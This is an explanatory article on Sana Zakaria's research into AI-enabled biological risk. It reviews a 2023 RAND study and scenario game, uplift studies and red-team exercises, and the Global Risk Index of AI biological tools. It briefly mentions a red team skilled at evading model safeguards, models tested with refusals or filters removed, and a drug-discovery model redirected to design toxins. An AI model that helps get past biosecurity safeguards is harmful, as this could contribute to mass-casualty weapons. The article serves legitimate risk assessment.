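# Sana Zakaria on AI-enabled biological risk and the oversight of dual-use life sciences

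## Zakaria's career and the 2023 study of machine learning and gene editing

Sana Zakaria trained as a neurobiologist and now works on technology policy at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND. She studies which tasks in biology artificial intelligence (AI) makes easier, who becomes able to do them, and how governments and scientists should respond to the risk that someone uses the results to cause harm. She does most of this work with other researchers. It includes a 2023 study of machine learning and gene editing, and the Global Risk Index of 2025, which assesses AI tools built for biology.

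### Career

Zakaria earned her doctorate in neurobiology at King's College London and stayed on for postdoctoral work. *Dr Sana Zakaria*, the older of two undated profiles from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), lists her subsequent jobs. She ran strategic performance and impact at the British Heart Foundation, then became Head of Impact at the NIHR, the UK's public funder of health research, before joining RAND Europe as a research leader.

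By September 2024, Zakaria was leading the evaluation of PATH-SAFE, a UK pilot programme to join up the genomic surveillance of pathogens, according to the International Science Council's page *Dr. Sana Zakaria*. *Sana Zakaria*, an undated page from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, must come from about the same time, since she was still preparing the Global Risk Index. It also lists her work with the UK Ministry of Defence on bioattribution (tracing a biological agent to its source) and her seat on an expert group advising on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning biological weapons.

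The newer Cambridge profile, *Dr Sana Zakaria*, also from CSaP, describes her as a senior research leader, a Global RAND Scholar for Pandemic Preparedness and head of the European team of RAND's AI Technology and Security Policy Center. Her most recent title is Director, Emerging Technology and Resilience, according to RAND Europe's *Frontiers of Technology Hub* page, which lists publications up to July 2026.

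### Some terms

Research or a tool is *dual use* if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Biosecurity* covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to the deliberate misuse of biology. *Engineering biology*, which largely overlaps with synthetic biology, means designing and modifying living systems for practical purposes. *Oversight* includes every mechanism for steering a technology, from treaties and laws to standards, guidelines and codes of conduct.

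A *large language model* is a general AI model trained mainly on text, like those behind chatbots. An *AI-enabled biological tool* is a specialised system that learns from biological data to predict or design molecules, genomes or experiments. Zakaria often calls it a "biological design tool". In the webinar slides *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) treats these tools as a different threat surface from language models. She also describes the dual-use problem, in which models that could speed up work on drugs and vaccines could equally serve someone with harmful aims.

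In AI testing, *uplift* is how much better a person performs a task with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. In *red teaming*, a group acts as an adversary to find out how a system fails.

### How the 2023 study worked

In October 2023, RAND published *Machine Learning and gene editing at the helm of a societal evolution*, a report by Zakaria, the engineer Timothy Marler and five co-authors. It examines what becomes possible when the two technologies are combined, and whether policy in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the European Union was ready for it. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Gene editing means altering an organism's genetic material, though the report also uses the term to cover engineering biology. The researchers accurately describe their study as a small-scale pilot.

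The study began with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of technical or policy change. A news aggregator collected articles from two sets of feeds, one of academic journals and one of trade news and company releases. Two team members selected those that looked relevant, and five researchers then coded 124 articles into a template that recorded, among other things, each technology's purpose, its maturity and the barriers it faced.

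The team used technology readiness levels to rate the maturity of 66 technologies that combine machine learning and gene editing. The scale runs from 1 (the basic principles have been shown) to 9 (the technology is proven, operational and commercially viable). The levels ranged from 2 to 6 and averaged 4.4. Level 4 means that a technology works in the laboratory, and level 5 that it works in a setting like the one where people will use it. Team members estimated the levels themselves from the articles, and an average of ranked levels is imprecise, but the results suggest that most of this field had barely moved beyond the laboratory in 2023.

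Two tools could be considered exceptions, though not by their scores. The deep learning model AlphaFold had already predicted the three-dimensional structures of more than 200 million proteins, nearly all known proteins. A program called the Automated Recommendation Tool helped engineers design microbes that make biofuel or beer, without a detailed account of how the microbes work.

The team also interviewed 14 experts from government, academia, industry and non-governmental organisations, usually for an hour each. All agreed that machine learning was speeding up biology, chiefly by making existing processes faster. The barriers they described were mostly mundane: fragmented and inconsistent data, scarce computing power, and too few people trained in both fields.

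### Two histories of policy

To study policy, the researchers built timelines of laws, funding decisions and technical milestones in each of the four places. They then sorted the policies by style, meaning how each policy came about rather than what it contained.

| Style | How policymakers act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Restrict or prohibit before any harm has occurred | EU rules on genetically modified organisms |
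| Proactive | Weigh benefits and harms early, in steady exchange with scientists | Ethical guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research |
| Reactionary | Respond to an incident or controversy | China's temporary ban on human gene editing in 2018, after a scientist brought edited embryos to term |
| Legacy | Stretch existing rules over a new technology | US use of older pesticide and toxic-substance laws to regulate gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population |

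In the two timelines, gene-editing policy developed alongside the science and mostly restrained it, while AI policy came in bursts and mostly promoted the technology until about 2021. Policymakers responded to a scandal in gene editing with bans and to a rival's progress in AI with funding.

Zakaria and colleagues conclude that geopolitics, more than technical progress, drove recent AI policy. Their main evidence is China's national AI strategy of 2017, which was followed by the EU's coordinated plan in 2018 and by national strategies from the United States in 2019 and the United Kingdom in 2021. The order of dates fits their conclusion but does not rule out that all four governments were responding to the same advances in deep learning, and they concede that cause and effect is "nebulous" in some of the parallel chains of events in gene editing. Their AI timeline also stops in mid-2023,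 so it misses most of the regulation that followed the arrival of chatbots.

The report's most important finding is that there was almost no policy covering the use of machine learning and gene editing together, a gap the team calls alarming. To show what such policy would have to address, the team turns to the related case of AI in medical devices. Regulators had tended to approve only "locked" algorithms, which cannot change after approval, and in much of the world it was unclear who would be liable when an AI-based decision harmed a patient.

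This gap comes from a quick search that found little, which does not show that there was nothing to find. The desk research used English-language sources from 2018 onwards and looked at the first five pages of results for each search. The language limit is significant because China was one of the four places under study. The paper says that a more systematic study might find more.

The report ranks dual use among the most significant risks. Interviewees worried about engineered agents that might cause disease and escape existing checks. Some pointed out that flexible models reduce the need for deep knowledge of biology, which opens the field to people who lack the background to work safely. One interviewee said the models of 2023 were not yet good enough to help anyone but an expert biologist make a weapon, but that access to machine learning had already lowered the barrier. These are opinions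 from a handful of conversations, and the study did not test whether AI makes anyone more capable of harm.

In the interviews, people in machine learning were less aware of the possible harms than people in biology, who have worked under caution and regulation for decades. If that is right, part of the oversight problem is professional culture, and new laws would not fix all of it.

### A game set in 2045

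In the second half of the study, the team developed three scenarios for 2045. They first listed 58 "drivers of change", factors that shape how the two technologies develop together. Each driver was neutral about direction, so the list included the pace of innovation rather than faster innovation. An internal scoring exercise cut the list to seven: relations between the leading states, market demand, demand from society, the pace of innovation, public attitudes, access to data and technology, and military interest. The researchers then sketched different paths that each driver could take and combined these paths into the scenarios. Innovation runs unrestrained in scenario A, lags behind demand in scenario B, and goes underground in scenario C.

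In Scenario C, one of the three, states cooperate on governing technology. Companies have lost interest, the public is hostile, innovation is gradual, and rules keep data sharing to a minimum. The scenario begins with a decade of tension in the 2020s. An engineered virus leaks from a North Korean laboratory and causes an epidemic in East Asia in 2028. Frightened governments negotiate treaties that regulate access to computing power, embargo the sharing of genetic sequences and ban the commercial use of human genetic modification. Research continues out of sight. By 2045, a black market sells enhancement drugs as intoxicants, criminals farm synthetic embryos for organs, and billionaires travel to secret clinics for illegal gene editing.

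On 5 July 2023, thirteen experts from government, academia, industry and RAND met online for three hours to play through these futures. The organisers divided them into groups representing the United States, China and Europe (the UK and the EU together). Each group had to propose three to five policies that its government could adopt in 2023 and that would work in any of the futures.

The American group proposed five:

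- build the capacity to create medical countermeasures on demand when a new biological threat appears
- regulate how scientists design and publish certain research, to slow down malicious actors
- make synthesis screening universal and mandatory, so that suppliers of DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are
- fund research to raise the health of the whole population to a new baseline
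- invest in large datasets that connect genes to physical traits

The players based the list on the view that no government could prevent every harmful application, so much of the protection had to come from defence and a fast response. That reasoning suits scenario C well, because a countermeasure works no matter who made the agent or whether they had a licence. Screening is less effective there, since an illegal supplier would skip it.

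The group playing China proposed banning the use of AI for gene editing, and for weapons that target genetic traits, outside therapeutic settings; building the two technologies into the country's growth model; and turning the country's advantage in collecting data into a strategic lead. The European group's proposals were the most cautious. It wanted laws limiting gene editing to disease prevention, shared norms and standards, stronger biosecurity against accidents and attacks, and a fairer global distribution of the benefits.

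Then the groups saw one another's lists and could respond. The American group moved to limit one-way flows of data to China, and the Chinese group aimed to dominate supply chains in AI and biotechnology. The American group also proposed the most cooperative idea of the day, an international knowledge bank on biosecurity that governments would contribute to and could draw from. One player said, "China, North Korea, and Iran also do not want to die of bioweapons." The group argued that terrorists and cults threaten every state, so even rivals share an interest in stopping them.

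Zakaria and colleagues say more than once that a game like this explores options and does not forecast outcomes. They add that different experts might have chosen different drivers, and that three hours left little time for detail. The participants also came from a limited range of countries, so the Chinese group's choices are evidence of little more than how these experts imagine Beijing would act.

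Some of the coverage was less careful. The Sociable's *Gene editing, AI could indicate 'start of posthumanism era'* (2023) attributed the phrase in its headline to one of the scenarios for 2045, but it came from the American players' plan for a healthier population. *AI and Human Gene Editing*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, a US group critical of heritable gene editing, placed RAND Europe on the "optimist side" of the AI debate. That is understandable given how favorably the report describes new medicines and crops, but odd given that it lists bioweapons among its main concerns.

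### What the authors recommend

The report ends with nine recommendations. Several are ones few people would oppose: study technology and policy together across countries, support international bodies and common standards, talk to the public, and train people in both fields. The report also recommends the knowledge bank from the game, with access controls to prevent misuse. The other three recommendations are more specific.

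Zakaria and her co-authors recommend, among other things, regulating both upstream and downstream. Upstream rules apply to data and underlying technology before anyone has put them to a particular use, and downstream rules apply to products and outcomes. Because nobody can foresee all the uses of such general technologies, regulators who act only at the source will miss some of them. But if they wait for applications, they will always be reacting. The American players had leaned towards regulating end products in biotechnology, but they also accepted that AI might need rules further upstream.

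Control of access to data is the upstream measure that Zakaria and colleagues favour most. They argue that hardware and software change faster than any regulator can follow, while classes of data stay much the same and both fields depend on them. This is a good reason to focus on data, but it is less clear that restricting access would work. The report describes GenBank, a public database with 19.6 trillion base pairs of genetic sequence, which exchanges data daily with partners in Europe and Japan. No rule can recall what people have already downloaded. Poor access to good data is also first on the report's list of barriers to beneficial work, so a broad restriction would hinder medical research. In scenario C, an embargo on sharing sequences helps drive research underground. The scenario is invented and proves nothing about real policy, but it raises the question of how far restrictions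 can go before they backfire. Zakaria and colleagues do not return to that question when they recommend controlling access.

The last of the three is that policy should change style as a technology matures. While a technology is untested, governments would act pre-emptively. Once it works in the laboratory, they would turn proactive and bring in scientists and companies. When it reaches the real world, they would rely on existing law and react nimbly to new uses, and if the technology then took a new direction, the cycle would start again. By the report's average of 4.4, the proactive style would have applied to most of the field in 2023, but the authors had found almost no national governments using it. The final stage is the weak point, because reacting to events is tolerable when mistakes are small and reversible, and mistakes with a dual-use technology may not be. The authors do warn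 against relying on reaction alone, and they call their scheme a simplified view that needs testing.

### The case for cooperation

Zakaria and Marler took up one of the report's arguments in a RAND commentary, *Nations Must Collaborate on AI and Biotech* (2023), published a week after the report and in the same week as the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They write that new sectors often form where technologies meet, and often in a "policy vacuum". They argue that because no country has a complete view of the field by itself, nations have to work together or fall behind.

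Zakaria and Marler acknowledge that international bodies can achieve little unless national governments want them to, but they argue that scientists can help create that political will. They say researchers should speak more often to people outside their field and point governments to organisations such as the World Health Organization and the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which have a record of writing guidance where states had written none. The stem cell society is the best precedent, since its 2016 guidelines became the default for researchers in all four places the report covers. Zakaria and Marler also cite a public dialogue on embryo editing that the University of Cambridge commissioned, in which participants learned about the subject in depth and discussed what they would accept.

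Guidelines of this kind work when scientists already want to follow them. They protect much less against a person who means harm or a government that sees biotechnology as a race. In the July game, experts sought data restrictions and supply-chain dominance as soon as they saw their rivals' plans. The American players' argument for cooperation is narrower and probably stronger, because it rests on a fear that rival states share and requires them to agree on little else. Zakaria and Marler's argument in the commentary would be stronger if they distinguished between threats from states and threats from individuals.

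## Whether AI lowers barriers to biological misuse

For the 2023 study, Zakaria and her colleagues collected other experts' opinions on whether AI makes biology easier to misuse. She made her own argument in The Biologist, the magazine of the Royal Society of Biology, in December 2024 and extended it in the January 2026 webinar on the Global Risk Index. The argument has four premises, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

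### The argument

Zakaria (2024), in *Regulating revolutions*, begins with "technological diffusion", the rapid spread of biological knowledge, skills and equipment. Machines that make DNA now fit on a benchtop, and "cloud labs" let customers run automated experiments remotely. Many scientific papers, biological datasets and machine learning programs are open to anyone. As a result, some people can now run experiments with little experience in biology or coding. The article gives no figures on how many such people there are or what they achieve, so we can't tell from it how large the change is.

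The next premise is that these capabilities are dual use. Zakaria reports Patrick Hsu's argument that AI could prove more useful for defence, for example by helping scientists predict how a pathogen will evolve. She also points out that people used biological weapons for centuries without AI.

Zakaria's third premise is that risk depends on the whole path from an idea to harm. She argues that to assess a threat, analysts need to know the sequence of events that would lead to it and the tools, expertise and resources someone would need along the way. A correct answer from a chatbot about one step therefore does not make an attack possible.

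The fourth premise comes from the 2026 talk, in which Zakaria warns against relying on the difficulty of using specialised biological tools as a protection against misuse. She argues that connecting such a tool to a general-purpose AI that can plan and reason, or building it into an agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself), "could lower misuse barriers".

Together these premises support a modest conclusion, that AI could lower barriers. They do not settle how far it has already done so.

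### Language models and biological tools

"Lowering barriers" can mean that language models help people with little skill do what experts can already do. A separate worry is that biological design tools let skilled people do what nobody could do before. Sandbrink (2023) made this distinction early, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, arguing that language models would widen access by teaching technical subjects, guiding laboratory work and eventually directing robots. Design tools would raise the "ceiling of harm", mainly for states and other sophisticated groups, in Sandbrink's view.

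Sandbrink noted that some small weapons programmes failed because their staff misunderstood the material they were working with, even when a trained scientist was in charge. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret, a problem that would shrink if AI and robots replaced part of the team. Sandbrink also suggested that if AI merely makes such weapons seem easier to build, more people may try, and one of them may succeed.

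Zakaria's 2024 article mixes the two worries in a single list of scenarios. Her 2026 talk separates them clearly, and some of its evidence concerns only skilled users. Zakaria cites researchers who used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made working viruses from them. This is strong evidence that design tools can produce working biological designs, but specialists did the work, and the viruses don't infect people.

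The premise about integration has gained support since the talk. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains why amateurs struggle to use specialised tools. Users have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, often write their own scripts, and interpret technical output. A general AI can take over much of this work without advancing biology. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND evaluation in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level, though most of the brief concerns what agents "may" do.

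*ABC-Bench* (2026) provides firmer evidence. It tests AI agents on multi-step tasks that need both biology and software skills, and the leading agents matched or exceeded human experts. In a real laboratory, an OpenAI model also wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. Both results make it harder to treat technical complexity as a safeguard, though neither shows that a novice could direct an agent through a whole project.

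### The 2022 toxicity experiment

Zakaria cites a 2022 experiment by Urbina and colleagues to show that a helpful tool can be used to cause harm. In her account, a biological design tool intended for screening drug candidates generated details of 40,000 toxins "without undergoing training to do so".

That description is imprecise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that the researchers deliberately redirected a drug-discovery model by rewarding toxicity instead of therapeutic benefit. Within six hours they had 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, some of which the model rated as worse than known chemical weapons. These were chemical compounds, and they existed only as designs on a computer. Sandbrink calls them "blueprints" and adds that chemical weapons cannot spread from person to person, which limits the harm they can do.

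Zakaria's usage is defensible in one respect, because her later index also counts software for designing small biomolecules as a biological tool. The experiment is good evidence for dual use but poor evidence about barriers, because specialists carried it out and stopped before the difficult work of turning a design into a substance. Under her third premise, analysts should look at that kind of step. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so it provides no evidence on whether chatbots help amateurs.

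### The uplift studies Zakaria cited

Zakaria cited two early studies on that question, one from RAND and one from OpenAI. Both tested models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's red-team exercise. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks to plan an attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. None of the plans was good enough to work. They averaged 3.30 with AI and 3.52 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

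Twelve teams are enough to reveal only a large effect, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had AI. One of the models also refused many of the detailed questions, so the exercise partly measured that model's safeguards. An extra team skilled at getting around such safeguards wrote the highest-scoring plan, but the researchers attributed the plan's biological strength to careful reading of the scientific literature.

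OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. A randomly chosen half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy and 0.41 higher for completeness than the other students.

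None of these differences was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They acknowledge in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested nothing else. The results don't establish that AI helps experts more than students, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, and the students had the standard one. OpenAI also pointed out that conventional statistics guard against false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

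Zakaria reports the main result of both studies correctly. She then says that the results hint at an advantage in accuracy and completeness, but this is true only of OpenAI's results, since the RAND teams with AI did slightly worse. She also calls for renewed and perhaps continuous testing because, she says, newer models such as "ChatGPT-4" had come out, although OpenAI had already tested GPT-4. Her call was still right, because the models in both studies were more than a year old by the time her article appeared.

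### Evidence since then

A later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), reached almost the opposite conclusion to that of the red-team exercise. Brent and McKelvey held long dialogues with three models from 2024, and all three gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Brent and McKelvey conclude that such models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

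Their dialogues show what information the models could provide, but not whether it gave users any uplift, because nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory and there was no comparison group with only the internet. That comparison is important because OpenAI had found detailed protocols for dangerous agents online more easily than expected.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international team of experts with advisers from more than 30 countries, states that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the report, nobody knows how much these capabilities raise real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making weapons. The question is hard to resolve partly because researchers who study AI help with weapons may inadvertently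 break national security laws or treaties, according to a warning in the report quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The evidence of uplift is now strong for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts without AI had also been tested on four of the sets, and the novices with language models beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

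### The objection from practical skill

Critics answer that much of what a scientist knows is tacit, meaning that it comes from practice at the bench and is hard to write down. On this view, a novice will still fail even if a chatbot explains a protocol perfectly.

The best test of this objection is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. For eight weeks the participants worked on their own in a real laboratory, on tasks that together model producing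 a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. With AI, 69% of people succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and generally got further through the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62 times.

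So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

The trial seems at first to support the critics. One of its authors noted in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, that leading models were already beating most virologists on written troubleshooting questions. Yet the novices mostly failed. Both groups also rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense if people learn laboratory technique by watching it done.

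*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates this by reporting an analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In the DNA assembly task, 56 people in the AI group had apparently ordered the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. Poor hands-on skill does not explain all the failures, because many people had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That figure may overstate the group's hands-on skill, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful workers.

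Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Bad advice was therefore part of the barrier, and that part is disappearing. Only another trial can show whether better advice leads to more success in the laboratory.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio also dispute the objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills. The trial supports their claim that beginners can learn basic techniques, as more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, far more than the organisers had expected.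 It gives less support to the claim that basic skills are enough, because so few people completed the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues also point to the thousands of students who learn laboratory work every year, but most of them have teachers.

Zakaria's focus on whole pathways partly answers the objection. She already counts skills and resources among the things an attacker needs, so her argument can accommodate the critics' claim about which step is hardest. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the sceptical case in very similar terms in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which appeared in the same month as her article. They argued that information is only one part of the chain and that no harm can follow without physical work. Her premise about diffusion offers a reply, because people who can hire a remote laboratory or have a robot do the work need less skill of their own.

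Her account doesn't estimate which step holds most people back, or by how much. Past attacks suggest that information was rarely the main obstacle. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon, even though much of the relevant science was public. If the main obstacle is laboratory access or practical competence, better chatbots may change little until that also becomes easier to acquire. The "risk chain mapping" in the Global Risk Index is a step towards such an estimate for biological tools.

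The objection also hardly applies to people who already have laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research using its Claude chatbot, and the users in all five were scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The Active Site trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so its results do not apply to scientists like these.

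## The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools

The Global Risk Index covers specialised biological tools, whereas the uplift studies mostly test chatbots. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published the index in September 2025. It rates advanced tools by how much they could contribute to misuse and how easily someone could obtain and use them.

Toby Webster, Barbara Del Castello and Sana Zakaria at RAND wrote the index with Richard Moulange, James Walker and Cassidy Nelson at CLTR. RAND calls it the first of its kind and offers it to developers, funders and policymakers as a way to assess tools. In her webinar slides, Zakaria describes the narrower purpose of deciding which tools deserve a deeper assessment, for example by running them. Rough ratings can serve that purpose as long as the most worrying tools rank near the top.

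### How the team chose the tools

The team first defined eight categories of tools. Four cover design: proteins, small biomolecules, genomes and genetic modifications, and viral vectors (altered viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy). Three cover disease: the properties of pathogens, their interactions with a host, and the immune system, including vaccine design. The last covers software that plans, simulates or automates experiments.

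The next step was a search for tools, which according to Zakaria found 890 in the scientific literature, 196 through expert suggestions, and 45 through a targeted search, for a total of 1,131. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the published report's total as 1,107, a difference too small to affect any of the conclusions.

Both totals depend on what qualifies as a tool, so neither is a complete count. *Biological AI models* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2026) drew on a dataset of only 480 models. A search that relies mainly on publications will also miss tools that companies or governments keep private, and RAND says the index covers publicly available tools.

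From the full list, the team shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, meaning those among the most advanced of their kind. It then cut these to a "minimal set" of 57 finalists. According to Zakaria's slides, the team chose the finalists to balance tasks within each category, types of tool and capabilities relevant to misuse. The finalists are therefore neither a random sample nor a ranking of the 57 most dangerous tools. The other 310 shortlisted tools have no rating, and some may be just as worrying as the finalists.

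### How the ratings work

The team gave each shortlisted tool two scores, one for misuse-relevant capabilities (what it can do that would help someone cause harm) and one for maturity and availability (how well developed it is and how easily people can get it). They combined the two into a composite score, which determines whether the tool needs action. They also looked at when and where tools came out, and mapped them onto a "risk chain", the series of steps between an idea and actual harm.

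As a hypothetical example, a university group builds a program to help design vaccines. It predicts which parts of a virus the immune system will recognise, so it belongs in the immune system category. The index team would probably find it through the paper that describes it. If it looked advanced enough, it would join the shortlist, and it would have a good chance of becoming a finalist if no similar tool was already there.

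To score its capabilities, the assessors would consider how far the same predictions could help someone with harmful aims. Suppose they give it a high score, but the university group has published only early results and no code, so the score for maturity and availability is low. The tool might then be rated Amber, the middle rating. If the group put the finished program online a year later for anyone to download, its predictions would be no more dangerous, but its maturity and availability score would rise and the tool might move to Red, the highest rating.

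The colours in this example are illustrative because Zakaria's slides do not include the scales or the rule for combining the scores. But if a tool's availability affects its rating at all, developers can change the rating through how they release the tool, and the rating can go out of date without any scientific advance.

### Results

| Rating | Meaning | Finalists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High priority for reducing risk | 13 | 23% |
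| Amber | Needs case-by-case review | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Several of the Red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Vaccine designers also want such predictions, so a Red rating does not mean a tool has no good use or that its developers should withdraw it. The index does not weigh benefits against risks, but Zakaria wants future assessments to include cost–benefit analysis.

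Protein engineering has the most tools in need of action, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a hackathon paper that builds on the index.

Many of the most worrying tools are easy to get. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that 8 of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open source. With so few tools, reclassifying one would change the share by almost eight percentage points. Availability also counts towards the rating, so open tools were probably more likely to be rated Red.

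The team found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. If developers were holding back the more dangerous tools, those tools should have been harder to get. The comparison covers only 57 tools, so it could miss a weak tendency to restrict dangerous ones, but it shows no sign of a strong tendency. Of these tools, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

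The full list includes tools from 76 countries, and the finalists come from 24, so no single government has authority over all the developers. The field is also growing quickly, with almost as many tools released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

### What the 23% describes

The index's best-known result is that 13 of 57 selected tools, almost a quarter, were rated Red. This is easy to misread as meaning that almost a quarter of all biological AI is dangerous. The 13 Red tools make up about 1.2% of the 1,107 in the published count, but that figure would also mislead because the team never rated most of the others, so the true share for the whole field is unknown.

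The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the 23% figure fairly well, applying it to the "highest-performing" tools rather than to the whole field. But that phrase suggests the tools were chosen by performance alone, and the team also selected for variety. The safety report also repeats the 61.5% figure for open-source tools and cites a different study, which found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

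The figure loses more context as others repeat it. Aryamehr Fattahi (2026), summarising the safety report for the UK website BISI, writes that 23% of "high-performing" tools have "misuse potential". That wording leaves out how small and selective the group was and implies that the other 77% have no such potential, although the index sorts tools by degree of concern and a further 26% were Amber.

The safety report's interim update of October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, had already taken a chart from the index showing the growing number of biological tools. That use is safer because it relies on the broad search and none of the ratings, though the search may have found recent tools more easily than old ones.

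### Capability and the chance of an attack

Despite its name, the index does not estimate the probability that someone will use a tool to cause harm. That probability also depends on who wants to cause harm and what skills and equipment they have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against analyses that "conflate capability with intent or operational feasibility". It also notes that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

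Nine months before the index came out, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* objected to focusing only on what biological tools can do "in the abstract". Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which someone had used such a tool to cause real-world harm. They also wanted researchers to assess how much each tool adds to what people could already do.

The index partly answers this objection, since it accounts for availability and the risk chain at least places tools in a sequence of steps. Comparing tools with existing resources is harder. A tool could have alarming capabilities and still add little danger if published data and older software would give an attacker the same help. The 2026 review calls this the question of marginal risk and considers it open. Zakaria recommends that future assessments include threat modelling, the study of who might attack and how, which suggests that she also sees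 a gap here.

Rating tools separately creates another problem, because people increasingly use them together. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Moulange, who co-wrote the index, predicts that people will soon put their biology questions to AI agents that call on a set of narrow tools. Two tools that need no action on their own could be more worrying in combination. Zakaria similarly warns in her slides that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries.

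The ratings also depend on expert judgement. The slides present interactive and computational testing as a step after the index has identified the priority tools, which implies that the assessors mostly relied on what was known about each tool rather than testing it. A shared scoring framework makes their judgements more consistent, but they still have to decide how useful a capability would be to an attacker, and they have few real cases to check against. Zakaria therefore recommends urgent evaluations and red teaming of the priority tools. If testing showed that many Red tools were harmless in practice, or that many unrated tools were harmful, there would be good reason to revise the method.

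### The unnamed finalists

The index doesn't name the finalists, so outsiders can't easily check its ratings. A scientist who knows one of the tools well can't say whether its rating is right, and a second team can't rate the same 57 tools and compare the results.

Manlangit and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to find out which laws and policies cover the tools. Without the list, they used a database of 361 protein engineering models from the research group Epoch AI. They could assign 103 of them to a country, including 42 to the United States and 11 to the United Kingdom. They describe the result as "a proxy for the GRI finalist pool, not identical to it". The proxy is loose because the database left out some influential models, and others dropped out because it classed them as general-purpose. Manlangit and colleagues may well be right about policy, but they can't show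 that any Red tool falls into a gap between the rules.

The case for secrecy is also strong. Manlangit and colleagues plausibly infer that the omission was deliberate, to avoid spreading hazardous information, and they follow the same practice. A would-be attacker could learn from a public list of Red tools which programs experts consider most useful for causing harm, and could then download the 8 of the 13 that are fully open source. Withholding the names gives only limited protection, because skilled biologists already know the leading tools in their field. It does more to hinder people who would not know where to start.

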